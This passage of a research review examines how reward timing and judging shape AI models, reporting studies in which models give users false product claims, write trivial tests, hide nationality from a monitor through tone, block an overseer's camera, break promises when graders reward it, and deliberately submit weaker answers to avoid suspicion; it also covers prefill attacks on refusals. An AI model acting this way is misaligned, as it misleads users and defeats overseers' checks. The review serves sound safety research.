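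Liu and colleagues also did not vary the delay or density of the reward. Their result shows that ordinary reward training can make behaviour less sensitive to the current task, but it does not show that late or rare reward is the cause. To test this, they could train one group of models with step rewards and another with reward only for completing the task, until both were equally good at it, and then give both groups a different task.

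Persistence fell when some of the responses that scored below average during training were each paired with a different but similar task and penalised there too. After reward training, it was 8.6, 1.1 and 28.4 per cent in the three environments, and success on unfamiliar kinds of task had risen by 12.7, 4.4 and 4.1 percentage points.

Much larger models also tend to act on cues in their surroundings. Liu and colleagues replaced the task with "xxxx" and told the models they could ask for clarification. In the household environment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still acted without asking in 81 per cent of its responses. It did so almost every time when the situation made the next step obvious, but only 29 per cent of the time when it had a real choice. This part of the study tested finished models, so it can't show which stage of training produced the tendency.

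### When reward teaches a model to switch

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found that reward can make a learner less likely to persist with a familiar action, even though that action has usually earned most of the reward. They trained very small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games, so they knew exactly what the models had learned before any reward. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80 per cent of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. A failed attempt with the key looks the same in both kinds of game.

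An ideal player becomes more confident that the lock has changed with each failure. If a share v of locks have changed, then after k failures:

chance that the lock has changed = v ÷ (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

When v is 5 per cent, the chance is 21 per cent after one failure and 57 per cent after two. With only one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice if the chance is above 44 per cent, so the player should try the key twice and then switch.

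Before reward training, the models chose the hammer 22 per cent of the time after one failure and 56 per cent after two, almost exactly matching these chances. GRPO training then rewarded them only for leaving the room in time. Afterwards, the rates were 10 per cent after one failure and 77 per cent after two. Training made the models choose the better option more often in both cases, because reward depended on that choice and not on matching the odds.

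This worked only if the models already tried the hammer often enough. The researchers made early switching rarer in the games that the models first learned from. When it made up about one in 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 training runs with small groups learned to switch. None of 90 runs did when it made up one in 232 or fewer, and training then reduced the model's already small chance of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

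The researchers could predict which runs would succeed by estimating how many groups of answers would include at least one attempt that switched and won. A run expected to have about 35 such groups had even odds of learning to switch. With groups of four, a standard run had 25,600 groups, so even odds required a winning switch in about one group in 730. The total number of attempts mattered less. When the researchers divided the same 102,400 attempts into groups of 256, only one run in ten learned to switch, because a second winner in a group adds little. Models that had failed to learn a switch often learned it with four to eight times as much training.

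The figure of 35 applies only to these puzzles and this training method, and the largest model had 85 million parameters. Starting rates alone don't predict success elsewhere. With sparse reward in Clay and colleagues' experiments, one model went from 3.5 to 99.9 per cent on the film quotation, while another went only from 3.9 to 10.2 per cent on the competition problem. But the count helps explain the results in the grid games. If a model almost never completes a lap or takes the safe route, almost no group contains an example to reinforce, however finely the method assigns credit.

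The puzzle models became more responsive to evidence while Liu and colleagues' agents became less responsive to their task, but the results are compatible. Some locks in the puzzles had changed during reward training, so a model that ignored repeated failures lost reward. Liu and colleagues' agents lost little reward by ignoring the task description when their surroundings already suggested the right action. The studies also measured different things. The puzzle models' goal was always to leave the room, and the researchers measured how well the models chose ways to do so. Liu and colleagues changed the goal and measured whether the agent's next action changed with it.

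## Experiments on judging an answer at once or in hindsight

The timing of a reward is separate from how much the judge knows when giving it. Suppose a chatbot recommends a television. One judge scores the recommendation as soon as the conversation ends, and another first finds out whether the television suited the customer. If the training program waits for the score, the model gets one reward for the same text in both cases, and only the judge's information differs.

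### How a forecast rewards flattery

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually compare two responses right after reading them. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices and supplies the reward. When the value of advice depends on what happens later, people have to forecast it, and the advice itself can influence their forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training then favours whatever leads people to forecast a good outcome.

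For example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. The shop's data don't give the resolution of one model, but 20 per cent of similar televisions have 8K. Buying an 8K television is worth 1 to the customer, buying one without 8K is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. Buying this model is therefore worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1), or −0.6 on average. An honest chatbot says the resolution is unknown, and the customer leaves. Another chatbot says the model has 8K, so the customer becomes 90 per cent sure that it does and is keen to buy it.

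| Response | Value the customer expects | Average value in fact |
|---|---|---|
| "The resolution is unknown" | 0 | 0 |
| "It has 8K" | 0.8 | −0.6 |

A judge who rates the answer by the customer's expectations prefers the false claim, while a judge who sees the result will usually prefer the honest answer. Training can reinforce the false claim even if the chatbot doesn't intend to deceive.

Waiting for real results would be slow, and letting people act on bad advice could harm them. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate the customer's decision and its result, and show both to the judge. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). The simulator bases the result on the facts about the product, so a false claim by the chatbot can change what the customer buys but not what the television is actually like.

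Liang and colleagues point out that this protection doesn't require an accurate simulator, since the chatbot can't influence the simulator's mistakes. But a consistent mistake could still reward bad advice. If the simulator wrongly treated every expensive television as 8K, the chatbot would learn to recommend expensive ones.

They also calculate how far ahead the judge needs to see. If the judge sees N steps of consequences, the error in comparing two outcomes is at most:

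largest error = (discount factor)^(N+1) × range of possible rewards ÷ (1 − discount factor)

With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

### A shop assistant trained both ways

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of three options, while the customer had to ask about the features. Some features were unspecified. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the results and chose the better of two conversations, so no people took part in the training. It made 11,000 of these comparisons for each task.

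The researchers measured the simulated customer's satisfaction and the purchase's true utility, their term for how well it served the customer. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if they buy something that doesn't meet the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, paying $1,500 when a $1,000 model would have met the requirement gives 0.67.

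The table shows results for the shopping task with Llama-2-7B, a small language model. In PPO, the model keeps writing new responses for the reward model to score. In DPO, it learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | What the judge saw | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Also some of the results | 0.41 | 0.18 |
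| DPO | The conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Also some of the results | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate judgement, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K when neither did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of them had it. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. When Llama-2-7B itself acted as the simulator, PPO with hindsight still gave a true utility of 0.12.

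The researchers then had 200 people use two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, to shop for items that met a given requirement. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgement | Trained with hindsight |
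|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so a trainer using those immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. For the chatbot trained on immediate judgement, these ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility. The shopping task is easy to judge in hindsight, though, because one fact determines whether the purchase was a mistake. Career advice might take years to judge, and a simulator would have to predict much more.

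### Immediate approval in real conversations

Real users also seem to approve of some responses that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. For example, about 0.076 per cent of 1.5 million conversations had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, most often through flattering agreement. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than usual.

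In a study by Sharma and colleagues, some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it because the messages didn't sound like them. Liang and colleagues found the same gap between immediate and later judgement in their experiment. Sharma and colleagues' study is observational, so it doesn't show that training on ratings caused these responses, and they note that some people may want to defer to an AI.

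Training on longer conversations doesn't solve the problem if the judge is still easy to mislead. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an experiment from October of that year in which the reward was the average score of all the model's replies in a conversation. The model still exploited the reward model, partly with the same tricks it used when trained on single replies, such as asking several questions at once.

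### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Hindsight helps only if the outcome is a good measure of what the trainers want. If it isn't, a model can learn to exploit the measure, perhaps through a plan whose separate steps all look harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore propose the opposite of hindsight. In their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, an overseer rewards each step for how useful it seems likely to be, without seeing what it leads to:

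reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later

The training is myopic because the model learns at each step only from that step's reward, as it would with a discount factor of 0. The plan has to come from the overseer's foresight, so the model can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

The forecast is an estimate of value, and in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, a learner rewarded with such estimates stayed at the instrumental goal. A myopic learner avoids this because it compares only the next moves instead of adding up approvals over several steps. The terminal goal has a higher value than the instrumental one, so the learner moves on to it.

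Farquhar and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credited earlier steps with later rewards.

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. A grader scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem, and this score counted a tenth as much as the program's score for passing the tests. Suppose the model can write either thorough tests, of which its program passes 60 per cent, or trivial ones, all of which it passes. If both sets are correct, ordinary training rewards the test-writing step with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for the thorough tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the trivial ones. The myopic method gives the step 0.1 either way, so the model gains nothing by making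 the tests easy.

The ordinary model learned to write trivial tests. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The myopic model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers made the "correct" decision depend entirely on nationality, but cash flow also predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

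The ordinary model scored above 0.4 by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. The myopic model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality in an application didn't affect its decisions. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the ordinary model for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in the tone, so the monitor's penalty did not cause the hiding.

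The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid game in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both for twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, using the original experiment's data, that agents did this 91.5 per cent of the time after ordinary training and never after myopic training with ideal approval. The myopic agents did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time.

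*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that lists this method among its remedies, partly attributes agents' shortcuts to rewarding only the final result. But the ordinary models in the first two tasks also had step rewards, and they still learned to cheat. Step rewards did not prevent cheating while the reward for the final result could also reinforce the earlier steps that set up the cheating.

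### The cost in performance

A myopic model can miss good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In theory the method can find the best policy, but only if the overseer's forecasts are ideal.

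When the forecasts were less accurate, agents in the grid game had to learn from rewards several steps ahead to do the task well. Looking further ahead also made them more likely to block the camera, although some settings gave good performance without cheating even when the forecasts were very noisy.

Heath replaced the ideal approval with a learned estimate of whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. The lack of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. The agent also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training might have improved its performance or brought back the cheating.

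In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using their method on the systems of the time, which they thought could do only limited harm. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that reward hacking became increasingly evident during 2025. This strengthens the case for using the method despite some loss of performance, but only where the hacking takes several steps. The method doesn't prevent a model from flattering a user in a single reply, or from hard-coding the expected test results into a program.

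### A misled judge or an exploited measure

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a form of hindsight in the loan task by rewarding each summary according to the decision that a separate, unchanging model made after reading it. The summariser again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because these hints led the other model to make more "correct" decisions.

| Task | What goes wrong | Judging by forecast | Judging by outcome |
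|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | The customer believes a false claim | Rewards the claim | Penalises the claim |
| Loans | The outcome score favours using nationality | Gives no reward for hidden hints | Rewards hidden hints |

The two results are compatible because the flawed measure was the customer's forecast in the shop and the outcome in the loan task. A trainer's choice between the methods therefore depends on whether the judge's forecast or the measure of success is harder to corrupt.

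Farquhar and colleagues recommend judging by foresight for future systems more capable than people, and dealing with flattery by other means, such as giving overseers better help. They rank ways of forming approval by how much the approval depends on outcomes. One of the safest is for overseers to predict how they would finish the task themselves after the model's step. The least safe is to carry out the whole task and reward each step for the real result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

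Some newer training methods for agents also use hindsight, but for credit assignment. In *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model scores an agent's recorded action again after seeing its result, such as a message that the agent has picked up an apple. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a similar method. Real results are harder to manipulate than a customer's expectations, but Farquhar and colleagues exclude feedback based on an action's results because an agent could learn to produce results that only look good.

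### The goals each method would favour

Immediate judgement rewards a shop assistant for raising customers' hopes, while judgement in hindsight rewards it for helping them buy well. If a model learns to raise hopes under immediate judgement, the fault is in the reward, not in how the model generalized. To see whether the effects extended beyond shopping, Liang and colleagues gave unrelated tests to models trained only on the shopping task. On tests of whether a model invents or accepts false information, average accuracy was 44 per cent before training, 43 per cent after training on immediate judgement and 50 per cent after training with hindsight. The share of answers that changed to suit a user's stated preferences was 68.5 per cent before training, 70.0 per cent after training on immediate judgement and 66.7 per cent after training with hindsight.

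Hindsight training therefore seems to have taught more than how to describe televisions, but training on immediate judgements changed these scores very little. We also can't tell from the scores whether the flattering assistant was seeking customers' approval or was only in the habit of claiming that products had the right features. Researchers could test this by telling the assistant that customers will check every claim before giving a rating. It should become more honest if it was seeking approval, and keep making false claims if it was acting from habit.

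Farquhar and colleagues prove that the myopic method gives a model an incentive to influence the approval of its current step but not any later state or reward. The proof concerns what training rewards, so a model could still pursue a long-term goal it acquired earlier. In the grid game, however, an agent that already blocked the camera every time unlearned the scheme under myopic training, so the method can remove such a scheme as well as prevent agents from discovering it.

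These agents could have learned to do the task as intended or to do whatever the overseer approves, since both earn full reward when the overseer's judgement is good. To test which goal a trained language model has learned, researchers could give it a new overseer who openly prefers a bad plan and see whether the model follows that plan.

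## Whether models come to pursue reward itself

A model that does whatever its overseer approves of pursues something close to the reward itself. Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce such a model, and their arguments lead to different predictions about sparse and dense reward.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that most trained agents will not pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward when it must choose between getting reward and completing its task.

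In Turner's example, someone eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward signal in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Reward strengthens thoughts the person had, and these are mostly about pizza and friends. Someone who often thinks "this will be so rewarding" could come to pursue reward, but Turner sees no reason to expect such thoughts by default.

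He then imagines a trainer who presses a reward button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens whatever the AI uses to find rubbish and pick it up. If the AI later works out what the button does, it will decide whether to press it using the goals it already has, which concern rubbish. Pressing the button would train it to press the button again, and less rubbish would end up in the bin. The AI therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as people avoid a drug that would make them stop caring about everything else.

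Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this gives agents that seek reward no advantage over agents that simply pursue the task, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. He also dismisses proofs that some algorithms always end up maximising reward, because they assume that the agent explores thoroughly, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

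Turner admits some limits to the argument. He thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, so people do seem to care about reward to some extent. He also had not yet analysed pre-trained language models when he wrote it.

### Shard theory and the density of reward

Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory. In this theory, past rewards form "shards", which influence decisions when certain situations activate them. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke and contributes to a "friendship" shard. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied fits this description fairly well, since its attraction to the cheese depended on how close the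 cheese was.

If shard theory is right, we should be able to predict a learner's values from which situations brought it reward (its reinforcement schedule). In *Shard Theory*, Udell (2022) expects that a learner given enough rewards will acquire many proxies. Any proxy that the learner can represent and that brings in a little extra reward should gain some influence.

Udell doesn't compare sparse and dense reward, but his account implies that their effects differ. He suggests that the brain might use a crude rule that credits whatever a person was thinking in the last 30 seconds, minus what they were already thinking just before. If a learner worked on a task for an hour and received a reward every 30 seconds, the rewards would strengthen thoughts from every part of the task, each tied to its own situation. The learner should end up with many local drives, some of which may persist where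 they no longer help.

If the only reward comes at the end of the hour, the rule directly strengthens thoughts from less than 1 per cent of the task. Earlier steps gain strength only over many attempts, as each one becomes linked to the next. The learner should then have fewer drives, mostly about how the task ends.

This prediction may not hold for language models trained with GRPO, which credits every part of an answer equally. Such a model could acquire many small drives even from sparse reward.

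### Several goals that fit the same reward

Udell mentions a rival view, in which a learner acquires one proxy at random from those that fit its training. Sparse reward would then leave the goal underdetermined, because one pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, while ten such scores can carry up to ten.

Suppose a coding agent gets a reward only when its program passes a set of tests. It could be trying to write a correct program, to pass the tests by any means, or to do whatever the grader rewards. All three goals can earn full reward. If the trainer adds a reward for steps that a careful reviewer approves, an agent that only aims to pass the tests may lose reward, while one that does whatever the grader rewards will satisfy the reviewer too. Denser reward can therefore rule out some proxy goals, such as passing the tests, but it can't rule out reward-seeking in an agent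 that knows what the grader rewards.

Repeating the same sparse-reward training many times could help decide between the two views. Shard theory predicts a mixture of drives in each trained agent, while the rival view predicts one goal per agent that varies from run to run.

### Models that already understand reward

Turner's argument is weaker for an agent that already thinks about reward. A child enjoys juice long before learning about dopamine, but a language model learns about rewards, graders and cheating from text before it receives its first reward. It may therefore sometimes reason about what the grader will check. If this reasoning leads to higher scores, reward will strengthen it through the process Turner describes.

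*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, suggests that reward for outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking. Working out what the grader will score highly is useful under almost any reward, whereas a narrower proxy works only in some tasks. The more varied the tasks, the fewer narrow proxies would earn full reward in all of them.

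In 2025 Turner withdrew his argument that agents would form other goals before they learned about reward, because language models already learn about it in pre-training. He considered reward optimizers more likely than he had in 2022, but he still did not expect ordinary training to produce them.

Turner also denied that reward hacking had proved him wrong. A model that hard-codes the expected test results meets the task's specification in an unintended way, but it need not be pursuing the score itself. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic encouraged a Claude model to cheat in increasingly serious ways. The model changed its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. Turner added that a model's written reasoning can't settle whether it pursues reward, since a sentence like "to get higher reward, I should do X" is compatible with several motives.

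### Updating desires too little or too much

Turner's AI protects its existing goals by avoiding the reward button. Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI might work, asks what happens when an AI's desires stop changing too early or keep changing for too long. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he imagines an AI in which one process learns facts about the world and another adjusts desires to match the reward.

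If the second process keeps running, the AI's desires come to match the reward very closely, including its flaws. An AI rewarded for positive feedback might force people to give it. If the process stops early, the AI keeps whatever desires it acquired first, and it may apply a vague idea like "human flourishing" to new situations in ways that people would find wrong. Byrnes associates too much updating with reward hacking and too little with goal misgeneralization.

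If every reward changed an AI's desires by about the same amount, sparse reward would be more likely to change them too little, and dense reward too much. But Byrnes doubts that stopping early would reliably leave an AI with the intended desire. People show annoyance as soon as they catch an AI misleading them, so he expects this immediate feedback to teach it "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people".

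He is more interested in stopping updates selectively. He believes human compassion works partly this way. People learn compassion from others who are physically present, but don't unlearn it when they think about people who are absent.

### Whether shard theory fits people

Shard theorists use people as their main example of intelligent learners, so evidence about people matters to the theory. Critics point out that many human values are partly heritable, which poses a problem for a theory that derives values from past rewards. Shard theorists can reply that genes also shape which experiences a person finds rewarding. Critics also argue that people take many values from their culture and can override conditioned desires with deliberate plans.

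As people get older, they become better at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new punishment. Udell also acknowledges that the theory doesn't explain this improvement well, because it assumes a simple, inborn system for assigning credit.

The dispute is partly about what counts as reward in a person. De Font Reaulx identifies two requirements: reward should be simple enough to match the brain's inborn signals, but also something of basic value that a person tries to achieve. Turner's account keeps only the first requirement.

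### How far ahead a goal can reach

A model's goals may also extend beyond the period in which it can earn reward. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this possibility by separating two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the trainer finds natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the period over which training directly pushes a model to care about the consequences of its actions. If training lasts six months, the incentivized episode can't be longer than that, and it may be far shorter.

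An agent can learn to increase rewards that fall outside the episode it is trained on. In a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues, each day was a separate episode in which an agent could either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method, a relative of GRPO, learned to take the point. But some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, gave the points away almost 90 per cent of the time, although the researchers had set it to ignore rewards from later days.

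Carlsmith attributes this to Q-learning keeping an average of the reward that has followed each action. An agent that usually gives points away also usually receives 10 points from the day before, so giving seems to produce a high reward. The trainer in this case would be wrong to assume that training reinforces only plans that bring reward within a day.

Making reward denser doesn't necessarily shorten the incentivized episode. If each action gets credit for all later rewards in the task, training responds to the action's consequences up to the end of the task, whether rewards come at every step or only at the end. A longer task lengthens the episode. Farquhar and colleagues' myopic method shortens it to a single step.

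A short incentivized episode doesn't limit how far ahead a model's goals can reach. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. A model that wants as many coins as possible over all time may earn just as much reward in those ten minutes, so training doesn't discourage it from caring about later coins, though it doesn't directly encourage this either. Training might even be more likely to produce this model if the network can represent the unlimited goal more simply.

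Such a model might also seek reward as a means to an end. If it believed that a low score would lead its trainers to change its goals, it would have a reason to score well during training.

### Measuring the influence of the grader

Højmark and colleagues tried to measure reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and include both models that value reward for its own sake and models that pursue it as a means to other goals. This is broader than Turner's idea of a reward optimizer, because a model can count as reward-seeking without preferring reward to completing its task.

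The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated the grader's preferences as fact. They did this rather than describe the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the description or recognise a test. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on it, so the trained models could not copy the behaviour.

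The preferences concerned harmless choices in programming style, such as two equivalent ways to build a list. If a model learns only that the grader prefers one style, it may infer that users prefer it too. The researchers avoided this problem by training two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers the style and users prefer the alternative. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. The measure is:

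grader gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and users don't − how often it uses that style when users prefer it and the grader doesn't

If a model uses the style in 90 per cent of its programs in the first case and 60 per cent in the second, the gap is 30 percentage points. The researchers made similar comparisons that replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law.

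The method was applied to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the average grader gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints, though the increase was clear in some tests and small or uncertain in others. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at learning from the documents.

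### Honesty that depends on the grader

The researchers also tested whether the model would keep a promise, a choice that matters more than programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

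| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at a similarly high rate before it learned from any documents. The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed little, while the belief that it rewards honesty made the model keep its promise most of the time. A second test put the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader again had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large one on the late checkpoint.

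These results fit the concern that a model might behave honestly only while it believes honesty earns reward. They don't show that the model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, since it may still have cared about finishing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, gives a clearer example. A user asked a late checkpoint for an odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model answered "4". The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model behaves this way.

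### Checking the measure on models with known habits

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, except that the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers think that copy had learned its role less well than the others.

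They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. These models were rewarded when their solutions passed the tests, with no supervision of the steps, and they learned to edit the test files. On one style choice in short programming tasks, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to do that.

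Neither comparison shows that sparse reward causes reward-seeking. The researchers did not vary reward density in the o3 run, so the gap's growth over training can't be attributed to sparsity. Redwood's models learned from outcomes alone, but the researchers compared them with the same models before that training, not with copies that also received step rewards. The o3 result also comes from a single training run, and most of the tests were short.

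### Signs of grader awareness in newer models

Developers have found signs that newer models also keep track of their graders. Højmark and colleagues describe several examples from system cards, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was clearly thinking about being checked, but it was not simply maximising its score.

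Models can also track graders without mentioning them. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic monitored the model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

A model can notice a grader and still do what the user wants, so awareness of a grader doesn't by itself show reward-seeking. The card for Claude Fable 5 provides stronger evidence that this awareness affects behaviour. During training, the model increasingly distinguished tasks it could exploit for reward from those it couldn't, and it reasoned more about graders without saying so. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so some of that reward had depended on keeping track of the grader.

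## How reward placement affects refusal of harmful requests

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests that could help someone cause serious harm. The grader usually scores a response as a whole, but this training sometimes changes little more than the first few words. Developers can also score parts of a response separately, or change what earns a high score. These choices affect how reliably a model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones (over-refusal).

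### Refusals a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two small chat models, Llama-2 and Gemma, with versions that had no safety training. For each pair, they measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at every token of the same harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that, a pattern the researchers called shallow safety alignment.

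Once a model has begun a refusal, it needs little training to complete it, because it has already learned from ordinary text how refusals continue. The safety-trained Llama-2 began its responses to 96.1 per cent of harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the version without safety training begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. With the same opening, Gemma's rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent.

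A safety-trained model tends to continue a harmful answer if someone supplies the start of it. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as they supplied more of the answer's opening tokens.

Reward rarely corrects a model's tendency to continue a harmful answer once it has started one, because reward applies only to what the model writes in training. A model that consistently opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so it is almost never penalized for what it would write next. The puzzle models that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained had a similar problem with tools they almost never tried. Imitating example refusals doesn't help either, because people don't write refusals that start with half of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues added examples that did start this way and then turned into refusals, which made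 models harder to mislead.

### Why later tokens learn less

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that the training signal weakens as a response goes on. A later token affects less of the response than an early one and depends on more preceding text. In a newer Llama model, the KL divergence between the trained and untrained versions (a standard measure of how much their predictions differ) fell from about 1.8 near the start of the response to 0.5 later on.

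They then penalised tokens that the untrained version favoured more than the trained one. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful content. With this penalty, supplying the first four tokens of a harmful answer led the model to comply 0.2 per cent of the time, down from 47.5 per cent. Predictions of later tokens therefore matter for safety, but the result doesn't show why training had left them unchanged.

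*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) gives a simpler explanation. A language model tends to continue a text the way it began, so the later words of a refusal are easy to predict, and training on words the model already predicts well changes it little. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

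| Next token in the refusal | Probability before training | Learning signal (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| cannot | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| help | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| with | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| that | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The signals add up to 1.92, with 86 per cent of this coming from the first two tokens. Training makes the model much more likely to begin refusing but hardly changes how it continues. The same is true of methods that train the model away from harmful answers, because once a harmful answer is under way, its next words are predictable too, and training does little to make them less likely.

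Lyu and colleagues prove a general version. If the model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the effect of a small change in the network's weights on those predictions is at most:

largest effect = constant × √(2ε)

√(2ε) is 0.2 when ε is 0.02, and 0.02 when ε is 0.0002. The first update therefore leaves the later tokens almost as predictable as before, so the next update has little effect on them either. With small enough updates, this continues throughout training.

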